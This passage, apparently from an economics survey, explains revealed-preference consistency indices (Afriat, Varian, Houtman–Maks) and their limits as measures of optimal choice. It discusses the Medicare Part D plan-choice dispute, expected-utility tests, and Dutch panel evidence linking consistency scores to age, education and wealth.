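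Mahmood and Rehbeck also found that the usual pool was biased. In the same experiment, it made participants look too consistent on the Afriat index and not consistent enough on the Houtman–Maks index. They attribute the bias to the pool having only one simulated choice per budget. But if the simulated and real budgets come from the same procedure, that should only add noise to the pool's average, which should still match the average over participants. The simulated budgets may therefore have differed from the real ones in some way. Using each person's own budgets avoids the problem whichever explanation is right.

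For comparisons between large groups, the correction may not matter much. Among the 1,182 Dutch adults, people with easier budgets scored higher, but adjusting for this left consistency's relationships with age, education and income almost unchanged. Random budgets are no easier for the rich than for the poor, so the differences average out. Mahmood and Rehbeck also suggest avoiding the problem altogether by drawing one set of budgets at random, checking that it has enough power, and giving it to everyone.

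## What a consistency score says about optimality

An agent that beats the random choosers is following some pattern, but the pattern may still serve it badly. To get from a score to a conclusion about how well the agent chose, an economist can argue as follows:

1. An agent that maximizes one fixed, well-behaved utility function satisfies GARP.
2. This agent's choices violate GARP.
3. So under every well-behaved utility function, the agent could have afforded something better on at least one occasion.
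4. The consistency score gives the smallest shortfall that any of these functions allows.

The argument can prove that someone made a mistake without establishing what that person wants. Its conclusion holds for every well-behaved utility function, so it holds for the person's true one if that function is well-behaved. The meaning of "shortfall" depends on the measure. For Afriat's index, it is the share of the budget wasted on the worst purchase.

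A consistency score gives only a lower bound on the shortfall from optimality, because it is based on the utility function most favorable to the agent. The agent's actual utility function may be much less favorable, so even an agent with a perfect score can waste most of its money.

### Consistent agents that choose badly

As Choi and colleagues state, high-quality decisions maximize some utility function, but decisions can maximize a utility function without being of high quality.

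Suppose an agent's welfare is √(xy), where x and y are the quantities of two goods, but it always spends 90 percent of its budget on the first. With 100 to spend and both prices at 1, it buys 90 of the first and 10 of the second, so its welfare is √900 = 30. Buying 30 of each would have given it the same welfare for 60.

The result is the same at any prices p and q and any budget m. The agent buys 0.9m/p and 0.1m/q, so its welfare is 0.3m/√(pq). Splitting its spending equally would give the highest possible welfare, 0.5m/√(pq). Welfare rises in proportion to the budget, so with an equal split the agent could have reached the same welfare with 60 percent of the money.

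Yet an agent that maximizes x^0.9 y^0.1 would make exactly these purchases. They satisfy GARP on every set of budgets, so the Afriat index is 1 and further observations cannot lower it. If the agent spent 99 percent of its budget on the first good, it could have reached the same welfare with about 20 percent of that budget. As the share spent on the first good approaches 100 percent, the waste approaches the whole budget.

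The purchases themselves put a loose upper limit on waste. Because more goods are always better, a bundle as good as (90, 10) must contain at least 90 of the first good or at least 10 of the second. It therefore costs at least 10, so the agent can't have wasted more than 90 percent. This limit depends on how the agent divided its spending, not on its consistency score.

An agent can also bet consistently and still overpay. Suppose a heads ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. An agent with $10 to spend in each round buys only heads tickets. When heads tickets cost $1 and tails tickets cost 50 cents, it buys ten heads tickets and has an even chance of winning $10. Ten tails tickets would have given it the same chance of the same prize for $5.

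This agent also has a perfect score. If heads tickets never cost more than ten times as much as tails tickets, a utility function that values a heads ticket ten times as highly explains everything it does. Such a preference makes no sense for someone who only wants money, but GARP takes no account of the odds. (A separate test for dominated choices would catch this agent.)

A less consistent agent may do better. Suppose that in each of 20 rounds, one ticket costs $1 and the other 50 cents, with heads costing more in ten rounds and tails in the other ten. If the heads buyer cares only about its average winnings, it wastes $5 in each of the ten rounds when heads costs more, or $50 out of $200. A second agent with the same aim buys the cheaper ticket in 18 rounds, but buys heads once when heads costs more and tails once when tails costs more. It wastes only $10, yet its Afriat index is 0.5 because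 those two mistakes contradict each other.

### Changing tastes and circumstances

The lower limit holds only if the agent has a single utility function throughout. In the running example, the first purchase is optimal if utility is 0.5g + h, and the second is optimal if it is g + 0.5h. An agent whose utility changed from the first function to the second between purchases wasted nothing but still scores 0.8. If it had kept either function for both purchases, it would have wasted more than half of one budget.

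When tastes change, choices can violate a revealed-preference axiom without any of them being a mistake. Some economists would still call the agent irrational. Echenique treats unstable preferences as the standard model of irrational behavior, because enough instability can explain any data. He notes that Samuelson saw the weak axiom as a "consistency" condition, and that Gary Becker and George Stigler compared the permanence of preferences to that of the Rocky Mountains.

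Defenders of the fixed utility function also appeal to evidence. Echenique cites a 1981 paper by Landsburg, who used revealed preference theory to argue that British consumers' preferences stayed stable from 1900 to 1955. This support may be weaker than it seems, because GARP is easy to satisfy when incomes grow. The defense is simpler for laboratory experiments, because few people's tastes change much during one session.

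An agent's fixed tastes can also depend on circumstances. Someone buys an umbrella on a wet day, when umbrellas cost $5 and sunscreen costs $4, and buys sunscreen on a sunny day, when the prices are reversed. These choices violate GARP, but only because the record leaves out the weather. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, review several decades of research on how people violate consistency principles and conclude that choices reflect "subtle, yet often quite reasonable, dependencies on the environment."

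A violation that arises because relevant circumstances changed between choices isn't a mistake. The usual remedy is to record those circumstances and compare only choices made under the same conditions. But if an observer treats every choice as made under different conditions, no two choices can be compared and no mistake can ever be found. Someone therefore has to decide, on grounds other than GARP, that the weather is a good reason for choosing differently and that, say, the color of the price tag is not.

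### Missing goods and full cupboards

Polisson and Quah expect a rational household to buy its groceries cheaply, even though the record omits its other spending. In doing so, they assume that the household has a "sub-utility function" for groceries, which ranks them the same way whatever else it buys.

If that assumption fails, an unseen good can explain away any violation. Suppose the agent in the running example also bought a third good at a price of 1, taking none on the first occasion and one unit on the second. At the first prices, everything it bought on the second occasion would have cost 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is more than the 1 it spent on the first occasion. Its first choice therefore no longer reveals a preference for x1 over x2, and this removes the cycle.

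Adding an unseen good can make any data set consistent in the same way. If the agent buys enough more of it each time, every later basket would have cost more at any earlier prices than the agent spent then. Revealed preferences then run only from later baskets to earlier ones, so they can't form a cycle.

Whether the violation is a mistake depends on how the recorded goods interact with those missing from the data. A household may sensibly buy expensive hot dog buns in a month when sausages are cheap. But if its ranking of groceries doesn't depend on the missing goods, the household could have bought better groceries for less and kept everything else the same. Defenders can argue for this assumption case by case, and it is easier to accept for food as a whole than for buns. In an experiment, the participants' other possessions stay much the same from round to round.

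Storage causes a related problem, since people don't always consume goods when they buy them. Suppose a household drinks a jar of coffee and a box of tea every month. It buys a two-month supply of coffee in January and a two-month supply of tea in February. If coffee costs $5 and tea costs $4 in January, and the prices are reversed in February, the purchases form a cycle with an Afriat index of 0.8, although the household drank the same things in both months. It could have saved $4 by buying the tea first, but only if it had known February's prices in January and already had enough coffee for that month. Researchers try to reduce the problem by combining purchases over longer periods, as Echenique, Lee and Shum did with supermarket records.

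Saving money between periods does not explain a GARP violation, because the test takes the amount spent on each occasion as given. A household can spend little in one month and a lot in the next without violating GARP. If it divides its money between months to maximize its total utility, its purchases also satisfy cyclical monotonicity, the stricter condition behind the total money pump.

Saving can hide mistakes. Someone who feasts after payday and has almost nothing left by the end of the month may get a perfect score, even if steadier spending would have made them much better off. Polisson and Quah deliberately allow this because an observer can't tell this person from one preparing for a festival.

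### Overlooked options and coin tosses

People may also choose inconsistently because they fail to notice what they could have bought. Seror (2024), in *Semi-Parametric Approach to Behavioral Biases*, treats inconsistent choices as the choices of a consistent agent, distorted by some bias. The biases he considers include inattention, which keeps people too close to a default, and salience, which gives too much influence to whatever stands out. For each possible strength of the bias, he works out what the agent would have chosen without it and measures how consistent these corrected choices are. He then keeps the strength that makes them most consistent.

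Seror applied the method to the portfolio experiment with Dutch adults and to supermarket records. A correction for inattention or salience removed more than 99 percent of the violations without making GARP much easier for a random chooser to satisfy. But because the method selects the bias that makes choices most consistent, a good fit doesn't prove that people have that bias.

If Seror is right, the violations are mistakes. His example is a shopper who buys cheap snacks displayed at eye level but might have chosen healthier food with more attention. When Seror corrected the choices for such mistakes, his estimates of people's risk aversion fell, and the differences by sex and age became much weaker.

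Attention takes time, so a shopper who misses a 50-cent saving but gets home ten minutes earlier may have done well overall. The consistency score still gives a lower limit on the shopper's loss on the recorded goods, but the record omits the time saved. Inattention can also go undetected, because someone who never looks at the bottom shelf may choose with perfect consistency from the other shelves.

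Some agents choose at random on purpose. If an agent tosses a coin between two bundles it likes equally, and it can afford nothing better, its choices still satisfy GARP. Indifference can't explain the inconsistency in the running example, because each time the agent could have afforded more of both goods than the rejected bundle contained. An agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to randomize except between equally good options, since the average utility of several options is never higher than the utility of the best one.

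Some people prefer a coin toss to either outcome. Suppose a parent can afford one outing a month and tosses a coin to decide which child's favorite it will be. Each child's outing may happen to win the toss in the month when it costs more than the other child's, which violates GARP. The violation need not be a mistake, because the parent was choosing a fair procedure rather than a particular outing. Experimenters can check for such motives by offering the coin toss as an explicit option, or by repeating each budget and studying how often people choose each bundle.

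### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

Two groups of economists reached opposite conclusions about the market for Medicare drug plans because they made different assumptions about utility. Medicare is the US public health insurance program for older and disabled people, and since 2006 its enrollees have been able to buy subsidized drug coverage from private insurers. Buyers pay a premium and, depending on the plan, part of the cost of each prescription. In the first year, a typical buyer could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans.

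Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records to calculate what each of 477,393 people would have paid under every available plan, assuming that each person would have bought the same drugs under any plan. Only 12.2 percent had chosen the cheapest plan, and on average people could have saved 30.9 percent of their total spending on premiums and drugs. Some may have paid extra for protection against large bills, but over 70 percent could have found a cheaper plan with no more risk, measured by the variance of their costs.

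Abaluck and Gruber then assumed a particular form for the utility of a plan:

utility = β₀ × premium + β₁ × expected out-of-pocket cost + β₂ × variance + λ × plan features + δ × quality + an unexplained term.

A dollar spent on premiums costs the same as a dollar spent out of pocket, so a well-informed optimizer should have β₀ = β₁. Features such as the deductible matter only through their effect on costs and risk, so λ should be zero. In the estimates, people gave far more weight to premiums than to out-of-pocket costs, valued features beyond any effect on their own finances, and gave almost no weight to reducing risk. In the model, welfare would have been 27 percent higher if everyone had chosen rationally.

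In a comment on *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) allowed utility to be any function that rises as a plan improves. A choice then counts as a mistake only if some other plan was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. By this test, 79 percent of the decisions from 2006 to 2010 were consistent with basic axioms of consumer theory.

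The result depends on what the test assumes people can care about. The first row of this table comes from Abaluck and Gruber's original data. The last two rows come from two versions of the test in *Evaluating Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (Keane, Ketcham and colleagues, 2018).

| What people may care about | Choices in 2006 that count as mistakes |
|---|---|
| Cost | 88% |
| Cost and risk | 75% |
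| Cost, risk and brand | 20% |

In a reply, *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, Abaluck and Gruber (2016) objected that the weaker test has little power. If people may value brands in any way, choosing a Humana plan can't count as a mistake, even when a United plan would have saved thousands of dollars. People can then err only by choosing the wrong plan within a brand, and a brand typically offered two or three plans.

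In 2006, 38 percent of the people whose options included such a dominated plan chose one, and 46 percent would have if they had chosen at random. The theory's predictive success, which is the pass rate minus the pass rate for random choice, is therefore only 0.62 − 0.54 = 0.08. By 2010, the share choosing dominated plans had fallen to 23 percent.

The two sides also disagreed about how much people would have to value unobserved qualities, such as good service, for their choices to make sense. Ketcham and colleagues put the minimum at $47 for the median person. Abaluck and Gruber replied with an example in which someone chooses plan A. Plan B costs $10 less and carries slightly less risk, while plan C costs $300 less and carries the same risk as A. Valuing A's other qualities at $10 might explain choosing it over B, but only a value of at least $300 could explain choosing it over C. By Abaluck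 and Gruber's method, people could have saved a median of $166, and a mean of $246, without taking more risk.

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in their *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*, replied that they had meant the comparison with the best of the cheaper, less risky plans, which need not be the cheapest. In their example, someone would pay $34 for the chosen plan's quality when comparing the plan with the best alternative and $61 when comparing it with the cheapest. Abaluck and Gruber's method gives $50, which is a valid minimum only for the comparison with the cheapest plan. Using their own cost data, Ketcham and colleagues put the median between $47 and $138, and noted that even $138 was less than 10 percent of an average person's spending.

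The 27 percent welfare loss depends heavily on how one interprets the unexplained part of each choice. Abaluck and Gruber counted it as error, but Ketcham and colleagues argued that it could reflect real preferences that the data missed. When Ketcham and colleagues counted it as preference in their replication, the loss fell from 27.8 to 9.2 percent. Abaluck and Gruber's new estimate was 19.6 percent, or $272 per person. It fell to 16.4 percent when they counted unobserved characteristics toward welfare, and to 9.4 percent, or $134, when they also counted brand. Ketcham and colleagues conclude that treating the unexplained part as error creates about two-thirds of the original loss, while the share is about half in Abaluck and Gruber's new estimates.

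To test the model itself, Ketcham and colleagues added variables for the letters and digits in the plans' encrypted ID codes, which buyers had no reason to care about. The model implied that people would often pay as much for these characters as for real features. Abaluck and Gruber replied that nobody knew how the government had assigned the codes, which might be correlated with something that mattered. They also found smaller effects, with an extra "x" in the code lowering a plan's value by $71, compared with $386 for a large increase in the buyer's share of drug costs. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat every coefficient that theory doesn't predict as a mistake by buyers.

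Like a consistency score, the weaker test gives only a minimum for how far choices fall short of optimality. It finds choices that no increasing function of the listed attributes can explain, but it passes many others that may have been expensive errors. Abaluck and Gruber's model estimates the actual loss, but the estimate can be too high or too low if the assumed function is wrong.

Keane and colleagues, who include two of the critics, tried to combine the approaches. They note that the conditions on the coefficients could hold for every individual and still fail in pooled data, because people differ. Their model therefore divides buyers into three types: some weigh all costs correctly, some weigh premiums too heavily, and some are "confused" and respond to irrelevant features. People with Alzheimer's disease or depression were more likely to be confused. A later version of *Evaluating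 Consumers' Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* reports that the average welfare loss was small, but larger for people with dementia and depression.

Evidence from outside the choices can also help to identify mistakes. In a separate working paper, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) used survey data to determine which buyers were well informed, and based their welfare estimates on those buyers' choices. This method assumes that informed and misinformed buyers with similar characteristics want similar things, which we can't confirm from the misinformed buyers' choices.

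## Adding assumptions about the utility function

In the Medicare dispute, the size of the measured loss depended on which utility functions the economists considered. The same is true of consistency measures. Each is the smallest shortfall over all well-behaved utility functions, so ruling some out never reduces the measured shortfall and usually increases it.

In the running example, the average Varian cut is 0.1, so the agent wasted at least 10 percent of its budget on average, whatever its utility function. Suppose an economist also assumes that the agent would always trade one good for the other at some fixed rate, so its utility is ag + h, where g and h are the quantities of the two goods and a is a positive number. The best fit is a = 2, which makes the second purchase optimal but implies that the agent wasted 60 percent of its first budget, for an average of 30 percent.

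The additional 20 points could mean either that the agent made a bigger mistake than the general measure could detect or that the assumption about how the agent values the goods is wrong.

### Inconsistency and misspecification

Halevy and colleagues split the misfit of a restricted family of utility functions into two parts. Let M(F) be the average waste under the best function in the family F, and let V be the Varian index. Then

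M(F) = V + [M(F) − V].

The first term measures inconsistency, and is the same whatever family the economist chooses. The second, called misspecification, is the extra waste from considering only functions in F. It can't be negative, because V is the smallest waste over all well-behaved functions. In the running example, the total of 0.3 is 0.1 from inconsistency plus 0.2 from misspecification.

The formula was applied to data from the experiment in which 47 people each made 50 choices, dividing a budget between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to do so. The family of utility functions had one parameter for risk aversion and another for extra weight on the better or worse outcome. The table shows results for two participants, with waste averaged by root mean square.

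| Participant | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 0.1322 | 0 | 0.1322 |
| 209 | 0.0563 | 0.0288 | 0.0275 |

Participant 320 never violated GARP, yet the family describes this person's choices much worse than it describes those of participant 209, who did.

The word "misspecification" implies that the economist's model is wrong, which isn't always true. The agent that always bet on heads, even when heads tickets cost twice as much as tails tickets, made choices that satisfy GARP, so any misfit counts as misspecification under the formula. But if the agent only wants money and the coin is fair, a model that values both tickets equally is correct, and the agent is wasting its money. The formula measures how much an assumption adds to the misfit, but deciding whether the model or the agent is at fault takes evidence about whether the assumption is true.

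### Mirrored data and dominated choices

Choi and colleagues devised a test that the heads buyer would fail. In their portfolio experiment, the two assets were equally likely to pay out, so someone who cares only about the money should treat them alike. If such a person buys (x, y) at prices (p, q), then (y, x) is an equally good choice at prices (q, p). The test adds this mirror image of every choice to the data and calculates the Afriat index of the doubled data set.

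The heads buyer spent $10 on ten heads tickets when heads cost $1 and tails cost 50 cents. The mirror image of this choice is ten tails tickets bought at the reversed prices. Each bundle would have cost only $5 at the other's prices, so the two choices form a cycle and the index is 0.5. With the mirror image added, a single observed choice is enough to detect the mistake that GARP misses.

In general, swapping the two quantities saves (p − q)(x − y), which is positive exactly when the agent bought more of the more expensive asset. Such a choice is stochastically dominated, meaning that the agent could have had the same chances of the same payoffs for less money. Every dominated choice therefore forms a cycle with its own mirror image. If the goods in the running example were assets of this kind, both purchases would be dominated, and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

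The doubled data satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function that treats the assets symmetrically explains the original choices. (If a concave function explains the doubled data, the sum of that function and its mirror image is symmetric and also explains them.) Symmetry is easy to defend when the experimenter has announced equal odds, but it would be wrong for real investments, whose odds differ and may be unknown.

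### Expected utility on a grid

Expected utility theory also assumes that the agent weights the utility u of each amount of money by its probability. Economists usually assume risk aversion too, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

Suppose an agent has $11 to spend on tickets for a fair coin toss, and each winning ticket pays $10.

| | Price of heads | Price of tails | Heads bought | Tails bought |
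|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $3 | $1 | 2 | 5 |
| Round 2 | $2 | $1 | 1 | 9 |

The second bundle would have cost $12 in round 1, so there is no cycle. The agent always bought more of the cheaper ticket, and its choices pass the mirrored test too. But when heads tickets became cheaper, it bought fewer of them, which a risk-averse expected utility maximizer would not do. Let u′(n) be the extra utility from a little more money when the agent has n winning tickets. At an optimum, u′(2)/u′(5) equals the price ratio of 3 in round 1, and u′(1)/u′(9) equals the price ratio of 2 in round 2. Risk aversion requires u′(1) to be at least u′(2), and u′(9) to be at most u′(5). So u′(1)/u′(9) must be at least 3, which contradicts its value of 2.

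Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) test expected utility without assuming risk aversion. They look only at zero and the amounts the agent chose, here 0, 1, 2, 5 and 9 tickets. Pairs of these amounts form a grid. The choices fit expected utility if and only if one can assign utilities that increase with the amount, so that each choice is at least as good as every affordable grid point and better than those that cost less than the budget.

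Checking the grid is enough because u can be nearly flat between the listed amounts and rise steeply just before each one. A bundle off the grid is then worth hardly more than the cheaper grid point below it. In the example, only two conditions matter:

- u(2) + u(5) > u(0) + u(9)
- u(1) + u(9) > u(2) + u(5)

Utilities of 0, 5, 6, 7 and 10 satisfy both, so the choices fit expected utility for an agent that gains 1 unit of utility between two and five winning tickets and 3 units between five and nine. The contradiction came from assuming risk aversion. If the choices had failed the grid test, one could shrink the budgets until the choices passed, which gives a version of Afriat's index for expected utility.

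### Perturbing prices, beliefs or utilities

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2022), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, keep the assumption of risk aversion. Their measure is the smallest number e for which the choices fit expected utility if the agent misjudges relative prices by a factor of at most 1 + e in each choice.

In the ticket example, the smallest adjustment that makes the price ratios of 3 and 2 equal moves both to √6, or about 2.45. This changes each by a factor of 1.22, so e is 0.22. Alternatively, the agent may have known the prices but thought that heads had a 55 percent chance in round 1 and a 45 percent chance in round 2, or its enjoyment of money may have varied by the same factor depending on how the coin landed. The three explanations always give the same e because the condition for an optimum involves probability times marginal utility divided by price, so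 the same factor can be attributed to any of the three. De Clippel and Rozen's FOC-departure index, restricted to risk-averse expected utility, is the same measure on a different scale, e/(1 + e).

Echenique and colleagues calculated e for three experiments in which people divided 25 budgets between two equally likely accounts.

| Participants | Number | Median e | Number with an Afriat index of 1 |
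|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults, 2014 | 1,182 | 2.73 | 270 |
| US adults, 2016 | 1,119 | 2.53 | 210 |
| US adults, 2019 | 1,423 | 2.08 | 315 |

Only five of the 3,724 people fit the theory exactly. The median Dutch participant must have misjudged relative prices by a factor of 3.73 or more at least once, which is like believing that a fair coin has a 79 percent chance of landing heads. About a fifth of all participants had a perfect Afriat index, but their values of e varied as widely as everyone else's. On average, participants made dominated choices on six to nine of the 25 budgets, and some did so without violating GARP.

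In all three experiments, younger people and those with jobs were closer to expected utility. In the two experiments that included cognitive tests, people who did better on the tests were also closer.

A high value of e can result from a small mistake, because buying slightly more of the more expensive asset requires 1 + e to be at least the price ratio. One participant in the 2016 experiment divided the tokens almost equally every time, but put slightly more in the more expensive account on 64 percent of the budgets. This person's e was 4.39, far worse than the median, while the grid version of Afriat's index rounded to 1.000. Small errors in dividing the tokens seem a better explanation than misreading prices by a factor of five. Two other participants had low values of e, 0.62 and 0.78, but grid scores of 0.70 and 0.66, below the median of 0.73. Dropping each person's one or two worst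 choices did not change the general patterns.

Echenique and colleagues also tested whether misperceived prices could explain the misfit. They assumed errors small enough that a participant could plausibly confuse the perceived prices with the real ones. With the smallest errors they considered, they rejected expected utility for 30 percent of the Dutch participants, 11 percent of one American group and 21 percent of the other. Larger assumed errors led to fewer rejections.

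Using the wrong model also affects estimates of people's preferences. Participants whose choices were far from expected utility had much higher estimated risk aversion than those whose choices were close to it. Echenique and colleagues argue that such estimates are meaningless for people the model doesn't describe. A high Afriat index doesn't rule out this problem, since the index was unrelated to estimated risk aversion.

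The theory did no better when participants didn't know the odds. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2021), Echenique, Imai and Saito had students and a sample of American adults bet on balls drawn from urns and on simulated stock prices. Most participants satisfied GARP, but the vast majority did not fit expected utility under any fixed beliefs about the odds. A more permissive model, in which a cautious person considers several possible beliefs and judges each bet by the least favorable one, explained only one more participant. When nearly everyone fails a test, the theory probably describes people's choices poorly. Someone who accepts expected utility as the standard for good decisions can still call the failures mistakes, but must justify that standard by something other than the choices themselves.

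### Which imperfect fit is best?

If no utility function fits someone's choices exactly, an economist may want the one that fits best, to predict new choices or judge what would make the person better off. Which function fits best depends on how the economist measures fit. In an experiment with 203 students, Halevy and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the function's parameters. One was to minimize wasted money. The other, least squares, was to make the predicted bundles as close as possible to the actual ones.

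Each student first chose from 22 budgets. The computer fitted both sets of parameters, then offered nine choices between a safe and a risky portfolio, picked so that the two methods always made opposite predictions. The waste-based method was right in 986 of 1,827 choices, or 54 percent, a small advantage but too large to be plausibly due to chance. The advantage was larger for the 29 students whose choices, according to both methods, gave extra weight to the better outcome: the waste-based method was right in 62.5 percent of their choices.

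Both methods searched a family with only two parameters. Among all well-behaved utility functions, there is usually no best fit. In the running example, only functions that rank x1 strictly above x2 can bring the waste on the worst purchase down arbitrarily close to 20 percent, and none of them reaches it. If x1 is strictly better than x2, then by continuity so is a bundle slightly smaller than x1. That bundle costs less than 0.8 at the second prices, so the waste on x2 is more than 20 percent.

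Chen and colleagues prove that no utility function fits best for any data set that violates GARP under the Varian, swaps or least-squares loss. Under Afriat's loss, the same is true for all but a rare set of violations. The Houtman–Maks loss, which counts the purchases that a function fails to explain, always has a best function. With a suitable loss function, some narrower classes of utility function also avoid the problem, including risk-averse expected utility and homothetic utility, under which doubling two bundles never changes which is better.

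### Robust preference and the price of giving up soda

Chen and colleagues suggest drawing conclusions from all the functions that fit nearly as well as possible. They call one bundle robustly preferred to another if, for some benchmark function, every function that fits at least as well as the benchmark ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. In the running example, every function that keeps the waste on each purchase below 50 percent ranks x1 above x2, so x1 is robustly preferred to x2 under Afriat's loss.

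Different losses can rank the same two bundles in opposite orders. By the same reasoning, Afriat's loss ranks x1 above (1.01, 0.01), a bundle slightly larger than x2. The least-squares method ranks x1 below (1.01, 0.01), because it corrects the purchase of x1 and leaves the purchase of x2 almost unchanged, and so treats x2 as roughly the best bundle in a budget that included x1. An economist who wanted to give the agent the better of the two bundles would have to decide which purchase was the mistake.

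Chen and colleagues applied the idea to supermarket records from 267 American households, after dropping those that bought little soda and a few with very inconsistent choices. They divided non-alcoholic drinks into soda and everything else, and asked how much more of the other drinks a household would need to make up for 25 percent less soda. Only 16 households satisfied GARP.

Each household has two thresholds for the increase in the other drinks. Below the first, it robustly prefers its original drinks, and above the second, it robustly prefers the new combination. Using the Varian loss, the median first threshold was 10 percent and the median second threshold was 63 percent. With a 40 percent increase, about a tenth of the households preferred their original drinks and four-tenths preferred the new combination. For the remaining half, the records did not show which they preferred.

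The Afriat and Houtman–Maks losses gave similar results, even though the rank correlation between the corresponding indices of households' consistency was only 0.44. The Varian loss gave a narrower range than the Afriat loss for 92 percent of the households. The ranges remain wide because the method assumes little about tastes. Assuming a specific utility function would give a single number for each household, but the added precision would come from that assumption.

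### Recovering utility when prices are misperceived

A model of how an agent makes mistakes can make up for weaker assumptions about its tastes. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* considers an agent with quasilinear utility that has mistaken beliefs about prices but chooses optimally given those beliefs.

Suppose the price of coffee alternates weekly between $1 and $2 a bag. The agent wants three bags at $1 and one at $2, but it always acts on last week's price. So it buys one bag when coffee costs $1 and three when it costs $2, spending $7 every two weeks. The trader behind the total money pump would swap the two purchases and get the same four bags for $5. This swap also matches each purchase with the price the agent was acting on.

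The corrected record then puts limits on the agent's utility function. The agent would buy three bags at $1 each but only one at $2 each, so the two additional bags are worth between $2 and $4 to it. With enough variation in prices, these limits converge to the agent's true utility function, up to a constant. The economist can do the calculation by linear programming, without knowing which prices the agent had in mind.

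The same approach estimates how much the agent loses through its mistakes. Suppose prices tend to return to their average, with a share α of any deviation remaining after each period. An agent that acts on prices from k periods ago loses a fraction 1 − α^k of what it could gain by responding to current prices instead of ignoring prices. If α is 0.8, a delay of one period loses 20 percent of this gain and a delay of three periods loses 49 percent.

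The crucial assumption is that, over time, perceived prices have the same distribution as real ones. A shopper who relies on outdated prices meets this condition if prices have no long-run trend, but a shopper who always forgets a 10 percent sales tax does not. The second shopper's purchases look consistent, with a total money pump of zero, so the method would detect no mistake and would overestimate the value of everything the shopper buys by 10 percent.

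### Firms and bidders

In a game, the best choice also depends on what others do, so a test needs an assumption about how the players respond to one another. Dziewulski and colleagues credit Carvajal, Deb, Fenske and Quah (2013) with a test of Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and all sell at the resulting market price. In this test, demand may change from month to month, but each firm's cost function stays the same and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) never falls as output rises.

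Producing one more unit lowers the price slightly, which hurts a firm in proportion to how much it sells. At an optimum, each firm's markup, the price minus its marginal cost, is therefore proportional to its output. Suppose that in one month the price is $12, firm A makes 30 units and firm B makes 90. B's markup is then three times A's and can't be more than $12, so A's markup is at most $4 and its marginal cost is at least $8. If the price falls to $7 the next month and A raises its output to 40, A is selling its last units at a loss. No cost functions of the assumed kind are consistent with both months. But A may not have made a mistake, since its costs may have fallen or the two firms may have been colluding.

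Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) study advertisers who bid repeatedly for clicks. They assume only that bidders learn from experience, not that bidders respond perfectly to one another. A bidder's regret is the additional profit it would have made by using the best single bid throughout. Regret depends on how much a click is worth to the bidder. The researchers can't observe this value, so they look for all pairs of value and regret that fit the observed bids.

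| | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 100 | $60 |
| Always a lower bid | 70 | $20 |
| Always a higher bid | 120 | $80 |

If a click is worth v dollars, the lower bid would have increased daily profit by 40 − 30v and the higher bid by 20v − 20. A click value and a regret are consistent with the data if the regret is at least as large as both increases. The smallest possible regret is $4 a day, when a click is worth $1.20. If a click is worth $2, the regret is $20 a day. The economist can't tell from the bids which value is right, but an assumption about how well the bidder learns narrows the range. If the bidder's regret is at most $10 a day, a click must be worth between $1 and $1.50.

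## Evidence from people

Many economists now treat consistency scores as a measure of how well a person makes decisions in general. If they are right, a person's score should stay about the same over time and across settings, and people with high scores should do better in life.

The early experiments mostly tested whether people's choices satisfied GARP. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment on sharing money, only about a tenth of the 176 participants violated it. Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001), in *GARP for Kids*, offered children and undergraduates choices between bags of chips and boxes of juice. Seven-year-olds were already much more consistent than random choosers, and eleven-year-olds were about as consistent as the undergraduates. Either most of this ability develops in childhood, or the test was too easy to detect later improvement.

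### The Dutch panel study

The best-known evidence that the scores matter outside the laboratory comes from the portfolio experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Choi and colleagues recruited them from the CentERpanel, an online survey designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The survey records its members' education, income and wealth.

In each of the 25 rounds, participants clicked on a budget line to divide points between two accounts with equal chances of paying out. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 25 euro cents for each point in the winning account. No line offered more than 100 points, so the largest possible prize was €25.

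Although the average Afriat index was only 0.881, about 45 percent of participants scored above 0.95. Choi and colleagues broke the scores down by group:

| Group | People | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–34 | 219 | 0.920 |
| Aged 35–49 | 309 | 0.906 |
| Aged 50–64 | 421 | 0.863 |
| Aged 65 and over | 233 | 0.843 |
| Low education | 397 | 0.863 |
| Medium education | 351 | 0.881 |
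| High education | 430 | 0.899 |
| Household income under €2,500 a month | 269 | 0.856 |
| €2,500–3,499 | 302 | 0.885 |
| €3,500–4,999 | 345 | 0.882 |
| €5,000 or more | 266 | 0.901 |

Some of these characteristics are correlated. Older people in the Netherlands, for example, tend to have less schooling. With the other characteristics held fixed, people over 65 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than those under 35, and men scored 2.4 points higher than women. The highest and lowest income groups differed by 3.3 points, and the highest and lowest education groups by 2.6. A single survey can't establish whether people become less consistent as they age or whether the older generation was always less consistent.

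Scores varied far more within groups than between them. The standard deviation of the scores was 14 points, and all the recorded characteristics together explained only 7 percent of the variation. A quarter of the people over 65 scored above 0.98.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi and colleagues then asked whether consistent people were richer, choosing wealth because it depends on many decisions over a lifetime. They compared each household's wealth with the score of the member it had named as most involved in its finances. Wealth included savings, investments, property and business assets, minus debts, but not pensions. They dropped households with missing data or negative wealth, those whose financial decision-maker was under 35, and a few extreme cases, which left 517 households.

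In Choi and colleagues' main regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in the Afriat index was associated with 18 percent more wealth among households with similar income, education, age and family structure. For a household with the median wealth of about €93,000, that would be roughly €17,000. They give a range of 15 to 19 percent in the published article. The estimate was statistically significant at the 5 percent level but imprecise.

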